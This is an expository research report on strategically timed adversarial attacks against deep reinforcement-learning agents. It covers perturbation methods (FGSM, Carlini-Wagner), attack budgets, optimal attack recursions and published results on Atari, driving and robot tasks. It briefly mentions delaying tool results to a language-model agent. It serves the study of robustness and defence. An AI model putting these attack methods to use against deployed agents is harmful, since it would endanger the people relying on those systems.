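# Strategically timed adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents

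## Background: trained agents, what they observe, and how small changes mislead them

A strategically timed adversarial attack tries to make a trained agent fail by slightly altering what the agent observes at only a few chosen moments. The agent is trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) slightly altered the screen image that an agent received at two steps of the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. At step 25, the ball was far from the agent's paddle, and the change had no effect on the score. At step 84, the ball was close, and the same kind of change made the agent move down instead of up, miss the ball and lose the point.

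### What a trained agent computes

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation as a description that may leave things out. In Pong, the state includes the ball's speed and direction, which a single screen image does not show. Atari agents therefore usually take the last four images together as one observation, which gives the network access to movement, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Papers often write *s* for both the state and the observation. This is harmless in most of the field, but it is confusing here because the attacks in question alter the observation and not the state. In Pong, for example, they change the images that reach the network but not the ball's course.

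At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number (in Pong, +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one). An episode is one complete run, such as a game played to the end. The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may pick a fixed action for each observation, or give each action a probability and sample one.

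The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode of *L* steps:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_L$$

Training algorithms often use a discounted return, which multiplies a reward *t* steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. This makes later rewards count for less and keeps sums over very long episodes finite. Researchers generally score the finished agent by the plain sum, and "return" without a qualifier means that sum.

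Three more quantities describe how much is at stake at a given step. The state value $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state *s* onward if it follows its usual policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action *a*, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the usual policy after that. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

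In an invented Pong example, moving up has an action value of 0.80 and moving down 0.78 while the ball is far away. The values are close because the agent has plenty of time to correct a bad move. If it chooses between the two actions with equal probability, the state value is 0.79 and the advantage of moving down is −0.01. As the ball arrives, moving up is worth 1 and moving down −1. If the agent moves up 95% of the time, the state value is 0.90 and the advantage of moving down is −1.9. Action values and state values both assume normal behaviour from the next step on, so the size of a negative advantage is how much return the agent can expect to lose if an attacker forces that action once and then leaves the agent alone.

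No agent computes all of these quantities, and an attacker who wants to use them has to start from what the network does output. Four training algorithms recur in the literature on attacks:

- DQN (deep Q-network), from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), outputs one estimated Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the largest.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, outputs a probability for each action and, separately, an estimate of V.
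- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, outputs action probabilities on Atari games. On simulated robots it outputs the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its movements. It too learns an estimate of V.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, has two networks. One, the actor, outputs a single exact action, such as a set of motor forces, and the other, the critic, estimates Q for a given state and action.

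The differences matter to an attacker. A3C's probabilities directly rank the actions from most to least preferred. DQN's Q-values need one conversion, the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s,a_k)/T}}$$

The temperature *T* sets how sharply the probabilities favour the highest-scoring action. A robot trained with DDPG has no finite list of actions to rank, so "the least preferred action" has no obvious meaning. The attacker therefore needs another signal, such as the critic's estimates.

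### Adversarial examples and two ways to make them

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Researchers first noticed the problem in image classifiers, where the altered picture can look identical to the original. The change is called the perturbation, and the perturbation bound, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to a single observation.

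The cheapest standard method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from a cost *J*, a number that is high when the network with parameters θ answers wrongly on input *x* with correct answer *y*. The gradient of *J* with respect to *x* shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the cost. FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

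$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This takes a single gradient calculation. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a simple handwritten-digit classifier to 99.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by treating the model as a weighted sum of its inputs. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, FGSM would shift the output by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. An Atari agent that receives four images of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. At ε = 0.001, the sum moves by about 28*m*, as much as switching 28 pixels of average weight between black and white, each in the harmful direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, and the claim that they behave like one near a given input has not held up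 well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim and found that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM works anyway, so the arithmetic is best taken as an intuition for why many tiny changes can matter.

The second method is slower and more precise. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network give a particular answer *t*:

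$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term measures the size of the perturbation. The function *f* falls to zero once the network's answer is *t*; in one version that worked well, it is the amount by which the best competing answer's raw score exceeds that of *t*. The constant *c* balances the two terms. Carlini and Wagner searched for a good value by trying 20 in succession, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. About 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result, but even that is far more than the single step FGSM takes.

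This effort gives the attacker control over the outcome. The usual form of FGSM pushes the network away from the right answer without choosing what replaces it. Reversing the sign lets it aim at a chosen answer, though Carlini and Wagner point out that the method's design favours speed over finding the smallest change. A game-playing agent's "answer" is an action, and Lin and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner method to aim at the action the agent ranked lowest. They stopped each search once the largest pixel change fell below 0.007, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

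The attacker's speed matters little in a simulator, which can pause while the attacker computes. An agent playing at normal speed would be harder to attack this way because it makes decisions quickly. For example, a DQN agent that uses every third or fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames per second makes 15 to 20 decisions a second.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure it limits. The most common measure, written $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any one pixel. $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_0$ counts how many pixels changed. An $L_\infty$ bound lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an $L_1$ bound, which limits the sum of the sizes of all changes, lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels.

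### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, so it can calculate gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access and usually trains a substitute network on the same task, then crafts perturbations against the substitute. These perturbations often fool the original network too, a property called transferability. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Researchers use these labels loosely, and some "black-box" attackers in published experiments have the full training simulator and know which algorithm produced the agent, which is much more than an outsider would normally have.

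*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by what they alter. Most change the observations, the environment or the training data. Others change the reward signal, the network's parameters, or the action after the agent has chosen it. Some attacks happen during training, so the agent learns the wrong behaviour. In this report, timed attacks happen after training, when the policy is fixed, and change only the observations. The agent under attack is called the victim.

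The distinction between altering an agent's observations and altering its environment is less clear in physical settings. An attacker who paints marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car has technically altered the environment, even if the only purpose is to corrupt the camera's images.

### The first attacks on trained agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) began this line of attacks with *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, which tested whether agents share image classifiers' weakness to small input changes. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. All the agents had the same network architecture, so it could not explain differences between algorithms. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting points, kept at most three of the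 best, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

FGSM changes an input to push a model away from the correct answer, but a game doesn't label any action as correct. Huang and colleagues treated the victim's preferred action as correct, which is reasonable only if the victim plays well. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the image almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. To get a usable gradient, they applied a softmax with a temperature of 1 to the Q-values when computing the perturbation. The victim still chose the action with the highest Q-value.

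In many cases, perturbations with an $L_\infty$ bound of just 0.001 cut the return by half or more. That bound is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the change. The result shows how fragile these networks are, but the attack requires someone who can alter the pixel values after the image has left the screen or camera. Perturbations that concentrated the same total change in a few pixels did the most damage. In one Pong example, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one.

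DQN agents seemed more vulnerable than the others. That ranking is less certain than the general finding, which held for every game and algorithm, because each combination of game and algorithm had at most three agents (one for A3C on Seaquest). Attackers without access to the victim's network did less damage. Perturbations crafted on a substitute trained with the same algorithm worked better than those from a different algorithm, but in most games even those from a different algorithm lowered the return substantially.

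Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame the victim received, so their experiments show the total damage an attacker can do but not which frames mattered. Lin and colleagues studied that question in the same year and achieved the same effect by attacking about a quarter of the steps.

### Names for attacks

Lin and colleagues called an attack on every frame a "uniform attack". The name has caused some confusion with "uniform noise", which means random values drawn with equal probability from a range such as −ε to ε. A uniform attack can use carefully calculated perturbations, and an attacker can add uniform noise at a single step. The terms below distinguish the two.

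| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Every-step attack | Perturbs every observation in the episode | uniform, full-timed, fully-chanced |
| Timed attack | Perturbs observations only at steps chosen for their effect | strategically-timed |
| Random noise | Changes drawn without regard to the victim | uniform noise, if drawn from a uniform distribution |
| Attack budget | The largest number of steps in an episode that the attacker may perturb | Γ |
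| Attack rate | The share of an episode's steps that the attacker perturbs | |
| Critical moment | A step at which a wrong action lowers the return by much more than at most other steps | |
| Action preference gap | The probability of the victim's most preferred action minus that of its least preferred one | relative action preference |

Some papers use "budget" in a second sense. Huang and colleagues use it for the total amount of change within one image, which depends on the perturbation bound, not on the number of steps.

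## The timing problem: choosing when to attack with a limited number of steps

Lin and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Each step *t* of an episode of *L* steps has a switch $b_t$, which is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation and 0 if not, and a perturbation $\delta_t$. The attacker chooses all the switches and perturbations together so that the victim's expected return *R* is as small as possible:

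$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R(\bar{s}_1,\dots,\bar{s}_L)$$

$$\text{with}\quad \bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_{t} b_t \le \Gamma$$

Here $s_t$ is the true observation and $\bar{s}_t$ is the one the victim receives. The last condition is the attack budget, which allows at most Γ switches to be on. The formula doesn't limit the size of a perturbation, which Lin and colleagues controlled separately. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), a study of attacks on simulated self-driving cars, adds this limit to the problem as $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The bound ε limits which wrong actions the attacker can cause at a given step, and Γ limits how many steps the attacker can perturb.

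A schedule sets a switch to on or off at each of an episode's *L* steps, so there are $2^L$ possible schedules, or 1,048,576 for a 20-step episode. Allowing at most two attacks cuts that number to 211: one schedule with no attacks, 20 with one and 190 with two. In longer episodes, even a small budget leaves far too many schedules to try. An attacker can place ten attacks among 1,000 steps in about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways.

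The attacker also can't score each step once and pick the best Γ steps, because an attack at step 5 changes the victim's action and therefore every state that follows. Gradients don't solve the problem either, because the attack at each step can only be on or off. Lin and colleagues therefore split the task into "when to attack" and "how to attack". They attacked whenever the victim's action preference gap exceeded a threshold, and searched for each perturbation separately.

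This makes the computation manageable, but the rule no longer enforces the budget. Lin and colleagues varied the threshold and recorded the resulting average attack rate, so a single episode could contain more attacks than the average. Attacking a quarter of the steps also far exceeds the very small Γ in their formulation.

### The attacker's problem is itself a decision process

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to find the best attack exactly when the environment has finitely many states, observations and actions. The argument depends on the victim's policy staying fixed, which lets the attacker treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker alters an observation, the victim acts on it, and a new state follows. The attacker therefore has the same kind of problem the victim had in training.

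The standard model for choosing when to attack is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and choice. McMahan and colleagues call the attacker's version the meta-MDP. They divide each step into four moments when an attacker might interfere: the arrival of the state, the observation, the action and the reward.

The state of the meta-MDP records what has happened so far within the step. At each moment the attacker picks a value from a feasible set, such as all images within ε of the true one. At the end of the step the attacker receives its own reward, which is −*r* if it aims to minimise the victim's return. If the attacker can alter only observations, the feasible set at the other three moments contains just the true value.

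The best policy for the meta-MDP is the best possible attack on that victim, and it can be deterministic. McMahan and colleagues also proved that the meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original environment if rewards take finitely many values or the attacker doesn't change them. Standard planning algorithms can therefore find the best attack in polynomial time. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn the attack by attacking the same victim over many episodes. If the victim has a finite memory, the attacker adds that memory to the state, including any altered observations it holds.

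The number of schedules grows exponentially with *L*, and Lin and colleagues wrote that the size of the problem does too, but planning never lists the schedules. If two schedules bring a game to the same state at the same step with the same number of attacks left, the rest of the problem is the same for both, and the attacker needs to solve it only once.

However, "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states and observations. An Atari agent observes 28,224 pixel values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of conceivable observations has almost 68,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction could occur in a real game, but that is still far too many for a table. Attackers of image-based agents therefore use approximate rules or train a neural network to choose the steps.

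### Counting the attacks that remain

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, had already derived an equation for the best observation attack on a fixed policy. Their attacker may alter every observation, within a set of allowed changes for each state. The meta-MDP also sets its limits for each state, so it can express a rule such as "interfere only in this part of the map", but not "interfere at most ten times", because a count depends on what the attacker did earlier.

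Adding the number of attacks left, *k*, to the state solves this. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same method for agents whose cumulative cost must never exceed a limit. Adding that cost to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. The recursion below applies the method to the attacker, but it is derived here and does not appear in that paper.

Suppose the true observation shows the whole state *s*, and let $B(s)$ be the set of altered observations the attacker could substitute. Write $W_t(s,k)$ for the lowest expected return, from step *t* to the end of the episode, to which an attacker with *k* attacks left can hold the victim. The expected return when the victim sees observation *o* and the attacker has *k* attacks left afterwards is

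$$q_t(s,o,k) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}(s',k)\Big]$$

where $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$. The victim chooses its action from *o*, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state *s*. No reward remains after the last step, so $W_{L+1} = 0$. For every earlier step with at least one attack left,

$$W_t(s,k) = \min\Big\{\underbrace{q_t(s,s,k)}_{\text{wait, keep } k},\;\; \underbrace{\min_{o \in B(s)} q_t(s,o,k-1)}_{\text{attack, go to } k-1}\Big\}$$

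With no attacks left, the attacker can only wait, so $W_t(s,0) = q_t(s,s,0)$. The attacker works backwards from the last step, calculating one value for each combination of step, state and remaining budget. For $N$ states there are $L \times N \times (\Gamma + 1)$ values, so tracking the budget adds little computation.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proved a recursion of this form for a different problem, in which a planner faces an environment that may depart from its usual behaviour at most *D* times. At each step the environment either behaves normally and keeps its *d* remaining departures, or departs and has *d* − 1 left. The planner sees each departure and adjusts to it, whereas the victim of a timed attack keeps following the same policy.

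Mannor and colleagues also distinguish departures chosen in advance from departures that depend on how events unfold. Lin and colleagues' formula is of the first kind, because it has a list of switches, and the recursion is of the second, because it gives a rule for every situation. Suppose a ball arrives at step 10 or step 15 with equal probability, and an attack works only on arrival. An attacker with one attack who must choose the step in advance succeeds half the time, while one who can wait for the ball always succeeds. If neither the game nor the victim involves chance, a list works as well as a rule.

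Rearranging the recursion shows when an attack is worth using. The attacker gains by attacking now if

$$q_t(s,s,k-1) - \min_{o \in B(s)} q_t(s,o,k-1) \;>\; q_t(s,s,k-1) - q_t(s,s,k)$$

The left side is the damage from attacking now, and the right side is the damage the same attack could do if saved for later. When only one attack is left, the left side is the size of the negative advantage of the action caused by the altered observation (or the average over actions, if the victim samples its actions). When more are left, the usual advantage can be misleading because it is calculated as if no more attacks will follow. Practical attackers can also track how many attacks remain. Fan and colleagues' attacker receives this number as an input, along with the victim's observation and intended action.

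### An example to work by hand

Suppose a paddle sits under the point where a ball will land in 20 steps. A wrong action moves the paddle one unit away from that point, and a correct action moves it one unit back, but never past it. The victim always takes the correct action unless the attacker interferes, and each attack causes one wrong action. The victim earns 1 if it reaches the ball and 0 if it misses. It misses only if the paddle ends two or more units away from the landing point.

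One attack never works, because it moves the paddle by only one unit. Two attacks work only at steps 19 and 20. If the attacker leaves a gap between them, the paddle moves back to zero in the gap, and if the attacker finishes before step 20, the paddle recovers at least one unit. An attacker who picks two steps at random therefore has a one in 190 chance of success. A third attack doesn't help a random attacker much, because only 20 of the 1,140 possible triples work, or one in 57.

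The recursion finds the right pair without trying all 190. Each entry below is the smallest distance from which the attacker can still force a miss.

| Steps left | No attacks left | One attack left | Two attacks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The row for zero steps left is the rule for a miss, and each later row follows from the one above it. With one step and one attack left, a paddle one unit away is enough for a miss, because the attack moves it to two. With two steps and two attacks left, the paddle can start at zero, because the first attack moves it to one, which leaves the case in the row above.

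If the paddle is at distance zero with three steps and two attacks left, attacking would move it to distance one, with two steps and one attack left. The required distance in the table for that state is two, so the attack would be wasted. Waiting would leave the paddle at zero with two steps and two attacks left, where a distance of zero is enough.

The same comparison applies to earlier steps. With one attack and *n* steps left (*n* at least 1), the attacker needs the paddle to be *n* units away already. Attacking at the first step would leave the paddle one unit away with 19 steps left, but the attacker would need it to be 19 units away. The best attacker therefore waits 18 steps and then attacks twice.

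In this game, the victim can survive any single mistake, so before any attack, the advantage of a wrong action is zero at every step. An attacker who calculated the exact advantages at the start would find no critical step. Step 20 becomes critical only after the attack at step 19 succeeds. Because attacks can depend on each other in this way, an attacker can miss the best schedule even with a perfect measure of the harm from a single mistake.

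### A larger budget never hurts the best attacker

An attacker with a budget of *k* + 1 steps can still use any attack that needs *k* or fewer, so the best attack with the larger budget lowers the victim's return at least as much as the best attack with the smaller one.

The recursion gives the same result by induction, working backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step, all values are zero. Now assume that $W_{t+1}(s',k+1) \le W_{t+1}(s',k)$ for every state and every *k*. Since $q_t$ is a weighted average of these values plus a reward that doesn't depend on the budget, $q_t(s,o,k+1) \le q_t(s,o,k)$ for every observation. For $k \ge 1$, both options inside the minimum are then at least as low with the larger budget, so $W_t(s,k+1) \le W_t(s,k)$. For $k = 0$, the attacker with one attack can wait, which gives

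$$W_t(s,1) \le q_t(s,s,1) \le q_t(s,s,0) = W_t(s,0)$$

and completes the proof.

The proof doesn't imply that each extra attack adds less damage than the one before. In the paddle game, the first attack does no damage on its own and adding the second decides the outcome, so an attacker who built a schedule by repeatedly adding the single most damaging step would have no reason to start with step 19.

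If the attacker may choose a perturbation of zero, the best every-step attack does at least as much damage as any timed attack, because it can copy the timed attack by changing nothing at the other steps. Published attacks follow rules that may be far from the best, so this need not hold for them. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qiaoben et al., 2021) reports a timed attack on continuous-control agents that did more damage than an every-step attack. The every-step attack in that comparison therefore can't have used the most harmful perturbations. For instance, an attack that disturbs the victim as much as possible at each step may keep the victim from reaching the situations in which a later mistake would do the most harm.

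### Related problems with different limits

Limiting the size of each perturbation doesn't by itself create a timing problem. Zhang and colleagues' attacker faces such a limit at every step, so it has no reason to save perturbations for later. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead limits the total $L_2$ size of the perturbations over an episode and lets the attacker spread it unevenly across steps. Timing matters under that limit, but it doesn't fix the number of attacked steps. A total of 2 would allow four perturbations of size 1 or 400 of size 0.1, whereas a limit of four attacked steps would rule out the 400 small ones.

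Attacking at fixed intervals limits the number of attacked steps, but the attacker doesn't choose those steps for their effect. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that learn a predictive model of their environment, includes "sparse periodic attacks" at every *n*th frame. They represent an attacker who lacks the computing power or bandwidth to alter every frame. The attacker only has to count frames, but the attacks can be wasted. In the paddle game, ten attacks at every second step would never cause a miss, because the paddle would return to zero after each one.

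In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found a similar contrast in Pong. They attacked an A3C agent with FGSM at ε = 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, had little effect. Perturbing only frames where the agent's value estimate was high, about 120 times per episode, did much more damage. The number of perturbations was almost the same, so their timing explains the difference.

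Kos and Song also tried calculating a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between. This worked as well as calculating a new one for every frame and took a lot less computation. It is still an every-step attack, because the budget limits how many observations the attacker alters, and this method alters all of them.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, altered the victim's actions after it had chosen them. They compared two attackers. A "myopic" attacker could alter each action by at most *b*. A "look-ahead" attacker could spread a total change of *B* over a window of *H* steps, with *b* = *B*/*H* so that both had the same total. The look-ahead attacker simulated the coming steps on a copy of the victim and its environment, calculated a harmful change for each step,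 and scaled the changes to fit the total. It then applied only the first change, subtracted its size from *B*, and planned again.

Lee and colleagues tested a PPO agent in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, running ten episodes per setting. When the total size of the changes in each five-step window was limited to 3, only the look-ahead attack lowered the return. With a limit of 5, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack had a severe one. At still larger limits the difference shrank, as both attacks approached the most damage they could do. These results support distributing a limited budget unevenly over time, but they don't test an attack budget in the sense of Γ, because the limit applies to the size of the changes and resets after each window, so the attack can continue for the whole episode.

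Altering actions is also more direct than altering observations. It lets the attacker impose any action within the limit, while altering observations can cause only those actions that some feasible observation would trigger. McMahan and colleagues compared the two on a 10 × 10 grid in which the victim walks to a goal past cells of lava. The attacker could interfere in only two regions, but any number of times. The best attack on observations cut the victim's return from 3 to −100, and the best attack on actions cut it to −160.

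An attacker can also alter the timing of an agent's inputs. In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) delay authentic tool results on their way to a language-model agent, which changes the order in which the agent reads them but not their content.

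## Why a few chosen steps do more damage than random noise

Unlike random noise, the perturbations in a timed attack are designed to change the victim network's action and are reserved for steps where a changed action would do serious harm. The argument that timed attacks are far more damaging than noise rests on four claims: mistakes do more harm at some steps than at others, noise seldom causes a mistake, some mistakes can't be undone, and average scores under noise don't show which steps decide an episode's outcome. Each claim holds for only some agents and tasks.

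### The damage adds up over the attacked steps

The performance difference lemma gives the exact difference in expected return between any two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used it to compare the policy their training algorithm found with the best possible one. It also gives the return an agent loses under attack because, as *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out, a victim that receives altered observations behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy.

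For an episode of *L* steps, the lemma is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[R] - V_1(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} A_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The left side is the expected return under attack minus the expected return without one. On the right, the states and actions come from the attacked episode, but the advantages are for the victim's usual policy. The advantages have a subscript *t* because the value of a state depends on how many steps remain.

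Kakade and Langford stated the lemma for discounted rewards over an endless run. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves that version step by step and leaves the one for fixed-length episodes as an exercise. The solution is short. By definition,

$$A_t(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big] - V_t(s_t)$$

When we add this up over all steps, the value of each later state cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last step is zero because no reward follows it, so only the rewards and $-V_1(s_1)$ remain.

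At a step the attacker leaves alone, the victim draws its action from its usual policy. The average advantage there is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - V(s) = 0$$

since *V* is the average of *Q* over the victim's usual actions. Unattacked steps therefore contribute nothing on average. With $b_t = 1$ marking the attacked steps, as before, the expected damage is

$$V_1(s_1) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\sum_{t:\,b_t=1} -A_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

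The victim may lose the point many steps after the attack. The lemma assigns the loss to the step where the attacker caused the wrong action, because the expected return fell there.

The advantages also depend on where earlier attacks have taken the victim. In the paddle game, the attack at step 19 adds nothing to this sum and the attack at step 20 adds 1. Kakade and Langford similarly warned, based on the lemma, that advantages that look small in the states one policy visits may be large in the states another visits. The formula also assumes that the victim acts on its current observation alone. An Atari agent reads four images at a time, so one altered image can affect four decisions, and all four count as attacked.

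In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate a closely related quantity, the advantage of each perturbation in each state, and train a network to produce perturbations with a high advantage. The gain over earlier attacks that also took future rewards into account was about 3%.

None of this proves that the damage is concentrated in a few steps. If every wrong action did the same harm, ten attacks would do ten times the damage of one, wherever the attacker placed them. Whether some wrong actions do more harm than others depends on the task, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report relevant results in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. One of their attacks uses an image generator to redraw what the victim sees, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. They ran it at every step,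 and then at no more than a quarter of the steps, choosing those where the victim's highest and lowest Q-values were furthest apart. The table shows average returns over ten runs for DQN agents without defences. The last column, calculated from those returns, shows the damage from the quarter-rate attack as a share of the damage from the every-step attack.

| Task | No attack | Every step | A quarter of steps | Share of damage |
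|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.8 | over 99% |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 64% |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 44% |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | 55.0 | 5% |

If all steps mattered equally, attacking a quarter of them would do about 25% of the damage of attacking every step. The share was higher in Pong, AirSim and Freeway, although the AirSim returns varied a lot between runs. The Pong figure also overstates the timed attack's advantage, because the return can't fall below −21 and further attacks on a beaten victim add nothing. In Doom the share was far below 25%. Either a wide spread of Q-values is a poor guide to the important steps there, or the heavy losses come from keeping the victim in trouble for a long time. Attacking a quarter of the steps therefore does nearly as much damage as attacking all of them only in some games.

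### Random noise rarely changes the action

In the weighted-sum model from the background section, an attacker shifts the score by *nεw* if the agent has *n* inputs and every weight has the same size *w*. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$ at each input, and independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the whole sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. For an Atari agent, the ratio of the attacker's shift to this standard deviation is

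$$\frac{n\,\epsilon\,w}{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon\,w/\sqrt{3}} = \sqrt{3n} = \sqrt{3 \times 28{,}224} \approx 291$$

In the invented Pong example from the background section, the Q-values of moving up and down differ by 0.02 while the ball is far away and by 2 when it arrives. Suppose noise shifts this difference with a standard deviation of 0.02. While the ball is far away, the noise reverses the agent's choice about 16% of the time, and each reversal lowers the expected return by 0.02. When the ball arrives, a reversal would need a shift of 100 standard deviations, which will never happen. The noise therefore causes mistakes only where they do little harm. An aligned perturbation with the same bound shifts the difference by up to 5.8, enough to reverse the choice in both cases.

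Equal weights, however, are the best case for the attacker. If only 1% of the inputs had any influence, the ratio would drop from 291 to 29, and the aligned perturbation would shift the difference by 0.58. That would reverse the decision with the smaller difference but not the one with the larger difference. The calculation also ignores the curvature of real networks and assumes that each pixel's noise is independent. Noise that brightened or darkened a whole region would cancel less.

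The ratio also shrinks when the agent has few inputs. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences, includes a version of Lunar Lander in which the agent observes eight numbers. The same formula gives a ratio of only 4.9 for this version.

With so few inputs, an attacker may not need gradients at all. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a "naive" attack that draws several random perturbations at each step. The attacker checks which action the victim would take under each perturbation, then applies the one whose action has the lowest value in the true state. If a single draw has a 10% chance of causing a bad action, the best of ten has a 65% chance. In their experiments, this attack lowered returns, though a gradient-based one lowered them further. Agents with a simpler value estimate,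 built from radial basis functions, were more robust than deep networks, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation.

Recent measurements on simulated robots mostly support the claim about noise, with two clear exceptions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tested agents trained with PPO and with SAC (soft actor-critic, another algorithm for continuous movements) on four walking and running tasks. Within each task, random noise and the attacks had the same perturbation bound, and both altered every observation. The figures below are averages over 20 episodes for agents with no special defence, and the last column gives the worst result from any attack.

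| Task | Algorithm | Unperturbed | Random noise | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,018 | 3,122 | 871 |
| Hopper | SAC | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,895 | 3,953 | 540 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 5,866 | 5,601 | 337 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,628 | 5,586 | −404 |
| Ant | SAC | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 |

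Noise reduced the return of six of the eight agents by less than 5%, while the worst attack reduced the return of five of those six by more than 70%. The SAC agent on Ant lost 85% of its return to noise alone, and the one on HalfCheetah lost 42%, so robustness to noise can't be assumed without testing. By contrast, no attack did much harm to the SAC agent on Hopper.

Attacks on the PPO agent in HalfCheetah also did more damage when they targeted the whole episode rather than just the current action. An attack that pushed each action as far as possible from the usual one reduced the return to 3,821, while one trained to minimise the episode's total return reduced it to −128. Both attacks acted at every step under the same bound, so the difference comes from which mistakes they caused.

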